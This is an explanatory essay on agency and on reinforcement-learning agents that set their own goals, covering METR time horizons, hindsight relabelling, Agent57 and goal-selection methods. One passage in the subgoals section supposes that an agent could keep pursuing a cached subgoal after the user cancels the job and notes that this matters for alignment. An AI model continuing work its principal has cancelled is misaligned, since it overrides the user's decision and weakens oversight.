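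*Darwinian* creatures are born with their behaviour, and natural selection eliminates those whose behaviour works poorly. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things out and repeat whatever brings a reward. *Popperian* creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test an action in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad idea without risking their lives. *Gregorian* creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools from their culture, especially words. A bacterium following a chemical gradient is Darwinian, the stored-value learner is Skinnerian and the planner is Popperian.

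In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes a different sequence of agents, based on how they make decisions and monitor what they do. It begins with *goal-directed* agents, for which he uses lizards as a model. A lizard pursues a goal such as catching an insect, and can go ahead or hold back depending on what it sees. *Intentional* agents, such as squirrels, compare several possible plans before acting. *Rational* agents, such as chimpanzees, can also reflect on their own decision-making and understand why things happen. Humans are *socially normative* agents, who form goals together and hold themselves to shared standards.

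Dennett and Tomasello start their hierarchies at different points. Dennett's lowest creatures need no goals, and those at the next level need only repeat what has worked. Tomasello requires a goal and a decision from the start, so he excludes a simple worm that merely reacts to its surroundings and doesn't give learning from reward its own level.

They also classify animals differently. Dennett thought that mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates could to some extent sort through their options before acting, which would make them all Popperian. Tomasello puts lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees at three different levels. Dennett emphasises the tools we think with as what sets humans apart, while Tomasello emphasises cooperation.

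Neither ladder has a level for agents that invent their own goals. Tomasello's highest level comes closest, since two people who decide to build a shed together have made a goal that neither had before. But they qualify for that level because they share the goal and feel bound by it, and someone who decides alone to build a shed has invented a goal too.

### Are reinforcement learners agents?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin used criteria of this kind to ask whether artificial reinforcement learners count as agents. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Butlin assumes agency comes in several forms and argues that these systems have at least a minimal one. They interact with an environment and learn from feedback to act in ways that serve a goal. Both stored-value learners and planners pass this test.

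Butlin argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do more, and that we can reasonably describe them as acting for reasons. The lever example makes this plausible. When the planner stops pressing, we can find the reason in its calculation, where the food is now worth 0. The stored-value learner's 0.7 came from food, but nothing it uses to decide represents food.

The argument is weaker for minimal agency, at least if an agent must represent its goal. A stored-value learner, like a bacterium, need not represent one. Butlin could reply that the learner improves through its own experience, whereas natural selection produced most of the bacterium's behaviour. This is a real difference in how the behaviour arose, but it does not show that the learner represents an outcome.

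A system can also act for reasons in Butlin's sense without having any say in its goals. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) reserve "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". They accept that a Mars rover and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, do astonishing things by themselves, but it is not up to the rover whether to explore or up to AlphaFold whether to predict protein shapes.

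### How far ahead, and towards whose goal

How far ahead a system plans and who sets its goals are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

| | The goal comes from elsewhere | The agent made the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans a step or two ahead** | A rat pressing a lever for food | A toddler putting a spoon to bed in a cup |
| **Plans far ahead** | A chess engine | A woman who decides, unprompted, to sail round the world |

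A strong chess engine can search dozens of moves ahead for a goal that it did not set. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that the designer of a chess learner usually decides even how it represents the board. The toddler who puts a spoon to bed in a cup needs only two steps, fetching the spoon and laying it in the cup, but she came up with the goal herself.

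Setting a goal means deciding which outcomes get a value, and the lever calculation shows why deeper planning doesn't do this. The planner multiplies the chance of getting food by the food's value. Planning depth is the number of steps this calculation covers. Increasing it from one to ten would add more multiplications, but the planner would still take the food's value as given.

Experiments can easily hide the difference, because the experimenter usually supplies the goal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that this is why theories of learning have mostly taken goals for granted. They describe experiments in which children had to fetch things from around a room. Children who were simply asked to fetch them did so efficiently, while children asked to do it playfully added unnecessary steps, such as following patterns on the floor. The playful children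 had added a requirement of their own that the short route didn't meet, but they were not necessarily planning further ahead.

Molinaro and Collins also mention that some researchers see choosing a goal as the same sort of problem as choosing an action, since both involve comparing values. This view counts against a sharp separation between the two. Both choices may involve comparing values, but the chess engine has only one final goal, so it has no other goal to compare it with, however good it is at comparing moves.

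### Long tasks that someone else assigned

AI systems can now carry out long tasks, and their results show how far one dimension can advance without the other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

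*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results for public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. When the models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

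The trend is more certain than the exact figure. Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

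Equal multiples of the time horizon do not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon is an imperfect measure of planning depth. METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A model could do this by handling each problem as it comes up, without foreseeing any of them, but it would still have to keep choosing steps that serve one distant outcome.

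METR chose that outcome. Its standard tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can check the result. METR therefore gives the model both parts of a goal in the formal sense, a description and a test of success.

The November update also included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Faisal nevertheless reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Designing an evaluation leaves more to the model's judgement, but it is still an assigned task, and the time horizon could grow from a week to a year without any model having chosen its own task.

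### Subgoals

Planning far ahead may seem to involve setting goals. Nobody gives a model a list of every step in a task that would take a person a week. To repair a fault in a large program, the model might decide to reproduce the fault, write a test that detects it, and then search the program part by part. The model represents each of these aims, comes up with it, prefers it to alternatives and checks for success. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of "self-driving laboratories", robotic systems that form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and use the results to form new ones, for long periods without human feedback. Such systems appear to meet all four criteria for an autotelic agent.

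They do meet them, but only for instrumental goals, which get their value from the goal they serve. Suppose the model has a 0.2 chance of repairing the fault by guesswork and a 0.7 chance once it can reproduce the fault. If the repair is worth 1 and reproducing the fault costs 0.1, then reproducing it is worth

(0.7 − 0.2) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4

If the user cancels the job, the repair is worth 0 and reproducing the fault is worth −0.1. A planner would drop the subgoal at once, just as it stopped pressing the lever. But telling the toddler that nobody needs the spoon put to bed gives her no reason to stop.

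Some agents would keep the subgoal. Molinaro and Collins note that reinforcement learners can store the value of a subgoal that has often led to success, instead of working it out each time. The stored value would stay the same after the cancellation, just as the lever's value stayed at 0.7 after the food was devalued. The agent would then pursue the subgoal out of something like habit. Whether a subgoal could become a final goal in this way matters for AI alignment.

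The two dimensions do affect each other, as the objection says. An agent that plans only two steps ahead can hardly commit itself to becoming a doctor, so planning depth limits which goals it can usefully set. And an agent that can carry out long plans must come up with goals and test whether it has reached them, which is much of what an autotelic agent needs. But such an agent has judged its subgoals by how well they serve its assignment. Without an assignment, it would need another standard for choosing between goals.

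## How an agent that sets its own goals is built

Colas and colleagues describe a general design for an agent that is not assigned a task. The design starts with a goal-conditioned policy and has the agent choose the goals itself.

### A goal as a description and a test

In this design a goal g is a pair,

g = (z_g, R_g)

where z_g is a compact description of the goal, usually a short list of numbers, and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which measures how far a situation meets the goal. Suppose a robot arm can push a block along a ruler. For the goal of getting the block to position 10, z_g could simply be the number 10. R_g could return 1 whenever the block is within half a unit of position 10, and 0 otherwise.

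The agent does not need a separate test for every position. A single function, R(s | z), can take the description z as an input alongside the state s, so that it tests for position 10 when z is 10 and for position 6 when z is 6. The goal-conditioned policy, Π, takes the same two inputs and returns an action a:

a = Π(s, z)

The achievement function determines what counts as reaching the goal of 10, which is otherwise just a number, and the policy determines how the arm acts to reach it. The pair formalizes Elliot and Fryer's definition. The description represents the future outcome, and the agent is committed to that outcome in the sense that the description guides its policy.

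An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has five parts,

(S, A, T, ρ₀, R)

which are the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, the probabilities of starting in each state, and the reward function. The reward is part of the problem, so whoever writes the problem decides what the agent should achieve. Engineers can replace R with a set of reward functions, one for each goal, but they still write the whole set. The problem that Colas and colleagues pose for an autotelic agent leaves R out:

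(S, A, T, ρ₀)

This describes a world and what the agent can do in it, but it doesn't define success. The agent has to supply its own rewards, and the problem has no correct solution. One agent might learn to line up blocks and another to knock them off the table.

### The training loop

The agent starts with an empty memory, a policy, an achievement function, a goal space and a sampler, which picks goals. It then repeats the following steps.

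1. Observe the starting state. The block is at position 0.
2. Sample a goal. The sampler picks 10 from the goal space, which here contains the positions from 0 to 20.
3. Act. The policy takes 10 as its goal and makes three pushes, which move the block to 2, then 5, then 6. The time allowed for the attempt runs out.
4. Store the experience. Memory now holds three transitions, each consisting of the position before a push, the push itself and the position after it.
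5. Relabel. The agent draws transitions from memory and pairs some of them with a goal that it did reach. Here it replaces 10 with 6.
6. Compute the internal rewards. For goal 10, the three pushes earn 0, 0 and 0. For goal 6, they earn 0, 0 and 1.
7. Update the policy. The arm becomes more likely to make these pushes when its goal is 6.
8. Update the goal space. An agent that learns which goals are possible can record that the block can be at 6.
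9. Update the achievement function. The arm's test is hand-written and stays the same, but some agents learn their tests and would adjust them here.
10. Update the sampler. The failure at 10 may make the sampler pick 10 more often or less often, depending on its selection standard.

Replacing 10 with 6 is called hindsight relabelling. The attempt still counts as a failure for goal 10, but the agent learns from the same pushes how to get the block to 6. This works because the block moves the same way whichever goal the agent was pursuing. However, the agent needs an "off-policy" learning method, which can learn about one goal from actions chosen for another.

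Without relabelling, all three pushes would earn 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer them to any others. Relabelling lets even a clumsy attempt count as success at some goal. Because one network serves all the goals, learning to reach 6 can also change what the arm does when it aims for 10.

### Early systems, and what relabelling made possible

The first agents built to explore by setting their own goals came from developmental robotics, a field that models how children learn. From around 2007, researchers gave robots a growing collection of movements paired with their outcomes, which the robots could use to work out how to reach new goals. According to Colas and colleagues, these systems learned complicated physical skills, including tool use, but often generalised poorly and could not easily use camera images unless an engineer first designed a way to process them.

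Meanwhile, reinforcement learning researchers were training single agents to reach many goals, an idea that Colas and colleagues trace back to 1993. The difficulty was that an agent rewarded only for success may never succeed at all. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced relabelling as a remedy and explained it with an example from ice hockey. A player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. A standard learner learns almost nothing from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

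A puzzle shows the problem. The agent has to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. A row of 40 digits has about a trillion possible states, so an agent that starts out acting at random will practically never reach the target. The standard learner could solve rows of up to 13 digits, and with relabelling it solved rows of up to 50.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. The learner solved none of these tasks without relabelling and learned all three almost perfectly with it. The policy for picking up the box worked in two of five trials on a real robot. After they retrained it with small random errors in the box's position, it worked in all five.

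Relabelling also helped when the researchers cared about only one target. Rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target, a more obvious remedy, failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. One possible reason is that this reward penalises early pushes in the wrong direction, and some arms learned not to touch the box.

The training program drew the targets at random from a fixed area, so these agents did not set their own goals. The researchers also supplied a rule for identifying which goal a state achieves, which in these tasks was the object's position. An agent can relabel an attempt only with goals that its rule can express. If the arm turned the box upside down on the way to the target, it would get no credit for that, because its rule recorded only where the box was.

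### Kinds of goals

Positions are only one kind of goal. Colas and colleagues sort the goals in this literature into four kinds, each with its own description and achievement function.

| Kind of goal | Description z_g | Achievement function R_g(s) |
|---|---|---|
| One of several objectives | A code for objective i | R_i(s), the reward function for that objective |
| Target features | The features the state should have | −α × D(φ(s), z_g), or else 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε and 0 otherwise |
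| Constraints | A sentence, or another statement of what must be true | 1 if s meets the constraints, 0 otherwise |
| A weighted mixture | A list of weights β₁, …, β_N | β₁R₁(s) + … + β_N R_N(s) |

An agent with a list of objectives can choose any of them as its goal but cannot express a goal that is not on the list. In one surveyed system, the objectives were to reach different kinds of object, such as guitars and keys.

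For target features, φ(s) is the features of the current state, D is the distance between those features and the target, α is a scaling factor and ε is a tolerance. In the block example, φ(s) is the block's position. When the block is at 6 and the target is 10, the distance-based reward with α = 1 is −4, and the pass-or-fail reward is 0. The target can also be an image. A neural network then compresses the target image and the current camera image into short lists of numbers, and D is the distance between the lists. The engineer doesn't have to decide which features matter, but two scenes with similar lists may still differ in ways a person would care about.

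Constraints can express goals that have no single target. Many different outcomes satisfy "grow any blue object," for example. Some goals also require events to happen in a certain order, such as opening a yellow door after a purple one. An achievement function that takes only the current state as input cannot check the order, because two open doors look the same whichever opened first. Colas and colleagues list such goals as an open challenge and suggest giving the function a memory.

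A weighted mixture balances objectives that can pull against each other. Suppose a delivery robot gives speed a weight of 0.7 and saving its battery a weight of 0.3. If it scores 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for battery use, its reward is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

An agent can usually finish a goal of the other three kinds, for example by reaching the key, the position or a state that fits the sentence. A mixture need not have an end point, since a higher total is always better.

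### Degrees of being autotelic

Besides its policy, an agent of this design may learn up to four things: how to describe goals, which descriptions belong in its goal space, how often to pick each one, and how to test whether it has reached a goal. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it picks its own goals, even if engineers have written everything else. More advanced agents also learn some or all of the rest, so being autotelic is a matter of degree.

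The arm with the block is near the bottom of this scale. It picks its own target, but an engineer decided that goals are positions, that they run from 0 to 20, and that getting within half a unit counts as success. Most systems in the survey had predefined goals like this. Agents that aim for images usually go a step further and learn their goal descriptions from what they have seen, but they still use a fixed measure of distance.

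A few agents also learn the test. Some estimate how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, and reward themselves for reducing the estimated number of steps to the goal. Others use DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". The agent practises several numbered skills while a second network predicts which skill it is using from the states it visits. The easier the skill is to identify, the more reward the agent earns, so each skill comes to take the agent to a different part of the world. Colas and colleagues use the term "complete autotelic agents" for agents that set their own goals and learn their own tests. Even in DIAYN, though, a designer wrote the rule that rewards skills for being distinguishable.

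The scale does not rank every system sensibly. AGILE, a 2019 system, learned for itself how to test whether it had carried out an instruction, which is harder than picking a number between 0 and 20. Yet the arm counts as autotelic and AGILE does not, because AGILE's instructions came from outside.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) later gave a stricter definition, under which an agent is autotelic only if the process that generates its goals is entirely internal. An agent is "extrinsic" if its goals come from the environment, and "teachable" if other agents can influence how it generates its own goals.

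*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that picked and tested its own goals, although another program decided which of its achievements could become goals. The agent was trained in a text-based simulation of a kitchen. Its goals were phrases such as "a substance called water", and it checked for success by looking for the phrase in the simulation's description of the room. After each attempt, a program acting as a social partner relabelled the attempt with whichever of 14 relevant goals the agent had achieved. These were added to the agent's own list, from which it picked its next goals.

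The agent needed the partner to be selective about which achievements it labelled. The basic agent scored 71.9 on average across the 14 goals. When the partner labelled everything the agent achieved, the agent accumulated around 50,000 goals, such as putting containers inside other containers, and scored 0. An agent without relabelling scored 4.2, but it also stored its experience differently and did not choose its own goals, so relabelling may not explain the whole gap.

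Whether the agent chose its own goals mattered less. Another agent was given its goals from outside, and most were impossible because Teodorescu and colleagues had added 100 made-up substances to the list. It still scored 67.7, not significantly different from the basic agent's score. Apparently even an impossible goal can lead an agent to act in ways varied enough to learn from, as long as someone points out afterwards what it has achieved. The best agent scored 87.3. It preferred goals it could reach some of the time, and often kept exploring after an attempt or went straight on to another goal. A version with the extra exploration but without that preference scored 77.8.

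### Is Agent57 autotelic?

If picking goals is enough to make a system autotelic, some well-known systems may be autotelic even though their designers never described them that way. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presents the program as the first to beat a standard human benchmark on every game in a widely used set of 57 Atari games.

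At each moment in a game, Agent57 learns from a combined reward,

r = r_e + β × r_i

where r_e comes from the game's score, r_i is an intrinsic reward for novelty and β is a weight. It has 32 different policies in a single network, each with its own β and its own discount factor γ. Before each episode, a component called the meta-controller picks the policy that Agent57 will follow until the episode ends.

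Colas and colleagues suggest treating β as the description of a goal and the combined reward as its achievement function, which makes the goal a weighted mixture of rewards. If we count the meta-controller as part of the agent, Agent57 selects its own goals and is autotelic.

The weight β can change what such an agent tries to do. Badia and colleagues give the example of a room that is empty except for a coin, where the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the coin. If β is 0, the best policy is to take the shortest route to the coin. If β is high enough, it is to avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room. Someone watching would say the agent had a different goal in each case.

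But the proposal also suggests that we can make an agent autotelic just by redrawing its boundary, without changing its program. If so, "autotelic" may describe how we draw boundaries rather than the system itself.

Other properties of learning agents do depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that shrinks an Atari screen before its network processes it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. For many algorithms, this choice doesn't affect what the program does, but it can affect whether the program's estimates count as correct.

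In an example from Jiang, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action gives a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so it predicts a reward of 0.5 for both. If this limitation counts as part of the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations. If it counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward, and 0.5 is correct.

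*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues more generally that whether a system has any of these properties depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices that the observer makes. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, unless we adopt a further principle that rules this out.

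Abel and colleagues are right that we need to choose a boundary, but that doesn't make all choices equally good. If we drew the boundary around both the robot arm and the engineer who types in its targets, the pair would set its own goals, but nobody would conclude that the arm did. They leave open how to choose between frames, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

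Wherever we draw the boundary, Agent57's meta-controller learns from the game's score. It tracks how many points each policy has recently earned and favours those that did well. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which describes a later system built on Agent57, gives the same account of how the meta-controller chooses. So Agent57 explores when exploring helps it to score, just as a model repairing a program reproduces the fault because that helps with the repair. Novelty is at most an instrumental goal, and the final goal comes from the game.

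Agent57's predecessor, Never Give Up, picked among its policies at random, regardless of the score. The component that supposedly makes Agent57 autotelic therefore ties the agent's choices more closely to the score, a goal set from outside.

Badia and colleagues already describe the meta-controller as part of the agent, so the boundary may not be the main difficulty. It is less clear that β describes a goal. A weight of 0.3 on novelty is not a future state that Agent57 could achieve. The formal definition allows this, since it counts any reward function with a description attached as a goal, but such a goal is hard to reconcile with Elliot and Fryer's "future object". Colas and colleagues do not count systems driven purely by novelty as autotelic, so they would need to explain why making the strength of the novelty reward adjustable makes a difference.

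They could reply that people have goals like this too, such as being more adventurous on their next holiday. But a person can presumably think of adventurous things to do, like eating something she can't identify, and plan to do them. Agent57 has no list of things to try and only gets a reward when something turns out to be new.

It would be more informative to ask what each system's selection depends on, since the difference between them on this point stays the same wherever their boundaries are drawn. The meta-controller would have no basis for preferring one policy to another if the Atari games stopped awarding points. The arm's sampler could still pick targets without points if it picks them according to how much the arm has been improving at them.

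### Why evaluation is hard

Researchers usually evaluate a reinforcement learner by how well it does the task it was trained for, but an autotelic agent has no such task. Its success rate at its own goals is a poor substitute, because a robot arm that always aimed to leave a block where it was would succeed every time. Two agents are also hard to compare because, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, they may have practised entirely different things.

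Colas and colleagues would ideally have people interact with a trained agent, set it goals and find out what it is good at. This is slow and subjective, so they also list several proxies.

The simplest thing to measure is exploration. Researchers can measure how much of the environment the agent has visited, or list interactions they find interesting and count how many the agent has discovered. Neither measure shows that the agent can return to a place or repeat an interaction on request. To measure generalisation, researchers keep some goals out of the training and test the agent on them afterwards. This tests whether the agent can achieve goals on request, but only goals that the researchers thought worth including.

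Transfer is the most practical proxy. Researchers give the agent an outside task and check whether it learns faster or performs better than an agent with no earlier learning. Colas and colleagues warn against treating such tasks as the purpose of the earlier learning. Children do not play to prepare for any particular job, even if playing turns out to help.

Robustness tests add difficulties such as impossible goals, objects that the agent cannot control, or a world that changes over time. Researchers can also look inside the agent, for example to see in what order it took up its goals or whether it generates goals unlike those it has already met. This helps explain how an agent learns but gives no overall score.

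Sigaud and colleagues describe a two-phase test for comparing agents that lack common ground. The agent first spends a long time in an environment without any external rewards or goals. It then faces tasks that it could not have known about in advance, drawn from the full range that the environment allows. Agents with very different histories can take the same test, and those that used the first phase well should do better.

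The two-phase test does not show whether an agent would keep finding new goals forever, which is what Sigaud and colleagues mean by open-ended learning. To test for this, they suggest plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even slowly, rather than levelling off.

The extrapolation can easily go wrong, because two agents with identical early records can have very different totals later. Suppose two agents each find 100 new goals in the first month and 50 in the second. One agent's monthly count keeps halving, to 25 in the third month, so its total will never exceed 200. The other's monthly count is 100 divided by the number of the month, which gives about 33 in the third month, and its total grows without limit.

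An observer also has to decide what counts as new. An agent that counts to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on will never run out of goals, and Sigaud and colleagues accept that it would be open-ended to an observer who considered each number new.

### Practising on self-imposed goals: a result from 2026

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) tests whether self-set goals are useful practice, mainly by measuring transfer, exploration and generalisation. The agent is trained without any outside tasks, using a method called ULEE, and then tested on tasks it has never seen. It acts in simulated worlds of four or six rooms on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and sees only 5 by 5 squares at a time. The worlds contain objects such as keys, balls and pyramids, and rules that can turn one object into another.

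In each new world, ULEE first runs a *goal-search policy* to explore, and takes every fifteenth state the policy visits as a candidate goal. A *difficulty predictor* estimates how often the main policy would fail at each candidate after some practice. ULEE then picks a goal at random from those with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%, and the main policy gets a series of episodes to reach it. The goal-search policy earns more reward for finding harder goals, so it keeps looking for new challenges as the main policy improves.

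Unlike the agents described so far, the main policy never receives a description of its goal. It has to infer what brings a reward using only its record of past observations, actions and rewards. Pappalardo chose this design because the goal of a later task may be unknown, or may come in a form new to the policy.

ULEE is hard to classify under the definition. During training, the system as a whole generates goals, picks among them and tests for success. But only the main policy carries over to the new tasks, and it is not goal-conditioned and sets no goals. ULEE is therefore autotelic while it trains, but the agent it produces is good at finding out what somebody else will reward.

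The main policy trained for 5 billion steps, and the goal-search policy added 25% more. Pappalardo then tested the main policy on worlds and tasks withheld from training. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many of the new goals as an agent acting at random or one trained with DIAYN. Its average reward on a task also rose with experience, to as much as three times its initial level by the thirtieth episode. Versions that looked for candidate goals at random improved a little at first and then stagnated, so how the agent found its goals mattered.

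Agents that started from ULEE also stayed ahead of those that started from scratch when both trained for up to a billion more steps on a fixed set of 2,048 of the new tasks. But many tasks remained too hard. With only 30 episodes to adapt, the agent earned no reward on 60% of the tasks in two of the three sets of worlds.

Pappalardo gave the agent no tasks during training, but chose beforehand which features of a state could serve as a goal, and this choice also affected which tasks the agent did well on later. In the main version, a goal specified how many of each kind of object should be on the grid. In an alternative version, it specified the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid. Pappalardo tested both on a set of older grid tasks, where a perfect score is close to 1. On a task that involves unlocking a door, the version that counted objects averaged 0.75 and the version that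 used layouts averaged 0.02. In a large empty room, the version that counted objects averaged 0.23 and the other 0.53, although these scores varied a lot between runs. Unlocking a door changes what is on the grid, while crossing an empty room changes only where the agent is, which may explain the difference.

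## How goals are chosen and new ones invented

At the start of each round of training, the sampler picks the goal that the agent will practise. Picking at random can waste the agent's time, because most goal spaces contain many goals that aren't worth practising. Colas and colleagues point out that some are trivial and others impossible. A few are achieved now and then by luck, whatever the agent does, and others are out of reach until the agent has mastered something simpler. The agent therefore needs a selection standard. Most of the standards in use favour goals that are moderately difficult, goals that are new, or goals at which the agent's performance is changing.

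### Difficulty, novelty and learning progress

An agent learns little from a goal that it always reaches or never reaches. If p is its success rate at a goal, a common measure of how much it could learn there is

p × (1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, use this measure to select maths problems for training a language model. A simpler method is to set limits. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model tries each problem eight times, and the system drops the problems it solved every time or not at all. Aiming for the middle may not be the best policy, however. Colas and colleagues describe an agent that practised goals of every difficulty equally often, which seemed to make training more stable and to help on complex tasks.

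Novelty standards favour outcomes that the agent has rarely reached. Suppose a robot arm has pushed a block to position 6 on 90 occasions and to position 15 on 10. If it picked its goals by drawing at random from this history, it would aim for 15 only 10% of the time. To correct for this, it can give each outcome a weight of

n^(1 − k)

where n is how often it has reached the outcome and k sets the strength of the correction. With k at 0 there is no correction. With k at 1 the arm aims for each position half the time, and with k at 2 it aims for position 15 90% of the time. An even spread gives diversity, which is a property of a whole set of outcomes. A bias towards rare outcomes gives novelty, which a single outcome can have. Agents that work with images cannot count exact repeats, so they train a model to estimate how common each outcome is.

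An agent can reach varied outcomes without controlling which one it gets. A more demanding measure of diversity is the mutual information between the agent's goals, Z, and the states it reaches, S:

I(Z, S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here H(Z) measures how varied the goals are, and H(Z | S) measures how unsure someone would be about the goal after seeing only the resulting states. An agent that pursues eight goals equally often has an H(Z) of 3 bits. It scores 3 − 0 = 3 if its behaviour always reveals which goal it is pursuing, and 3 − 3 = 0 if the results look the same for every goal. DIAYN is designed to increase this score by rewarding skills for being distinguishable.

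Learning progress is the change in the agent's success rate:

LP = p_now − p_before

Ideally, the agent would choose goals by the learning progress (LP) it is about to make, but it cannot know this, so it uses its recent progress as a guide. Most agents use the absolute value, |LP|. One system that Colas and colleagues describe multiplies this by the failure rate, which gives (1 − p) × |LP|, where p is the success rate.

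The table compares these rules on five goals, using the success rate after practice as p.

| Goal | Success before | Success after | p × (1 − p) | \|LP\| | (1 − p) × \|LP\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Decaying | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

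Success at the coin-flip goal depends purely on chance. An agent that divides its practice in proportion to p × (1 − p) spends about 34% of it on the coin-flip goal, as much as on the improving goal, and learns nothing from it. An agent that uses learning progress instead gives the coin-flip goal no practice and splits its time equally between the improving goal and the decaying one. Multiplying learning progress by the failure rate shifts practice towards the goal the agent is worse at. The improving goal then gets 0.10 / 0.16, or about 62%, and the decaying goal about 38%. If the rule kept the sign of the change, the decaying goal would score below zero and the agent would go on forgetting it.

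These figures are for an agent that knows its success rates exactly. If the agent instead measures its success at the coin-flip over ten attempts before practice and ten after, luck alone produces an apparent change of about 0.18 on average, almost as much as the real change in the improving goal. With a hundred attempts each time, the apparent change is still about 0.06. So learning progress solves the coin-flip problem only if the agent can try each goal many times, or can learn about one goal from its attempts at others.

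Success rates can also hide progress. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of simulated soldiers that lost every attempt at one battle in the video game StarCraft. Its success rate made the battle look like the impossible goal in the table, but a recording showed the soldiers gaining a clear advantage in numbers before losing to a single remaining enemy. A model that could process video recommended more practice at that battle, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, but across their experiments, training guided by video also worked better than training guided by scores.

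### Predicting one's own progress

An agent with five goals can keep a separate record for each, but goals expressed in language can run into the millions. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where an agent can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. Each goal consists of an instruction and the set of available objects. "Grow lion" is impossible without water, for example, because the agent needs water to grow plants and plants to raise animals.

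Little-Zoo has about 20 million such goals, of which Gaven and colleagues used 25,000. About 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 involved picking something up, 800 involved growing plants, 175 involved growing herbivores and 25 involved growing carnivores. Training lasted 500,000 attempts. Spread evenly, that would be 20 attempts per goal, too few to measure progress on each goal separately.

With MAGELLAN, the agent predicts its success rate instead. Its language model converts a goal into a list of numbers, and a small additional network uses them to estimate the probability of success. Both learn from the agent's recent successes and failures. Related goals come to have similar lists of numbers, so an attempt to grow one plant also changes the estimates for plants that the agent has not tried to grow. MAGELLAN stores earlier versions of the estimator and calculates learning progress as

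|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C(g) is the estimated probability of reaching goal g. The agent then picks goals in proportion to this figure, except for a share of random picks that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

Gaven and colleagues ran each method eight times. MAGELLAN was the only one to reach at least 90% success on every type of goal without experts sorting the goals beforehand. An agent that kept separate records for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals the agent had not practised, MAGELLAN's average prediction error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for separate records, which contain no information about untried goals. MAGELLAN's average error was higher on carnivore goals, at 0.30.

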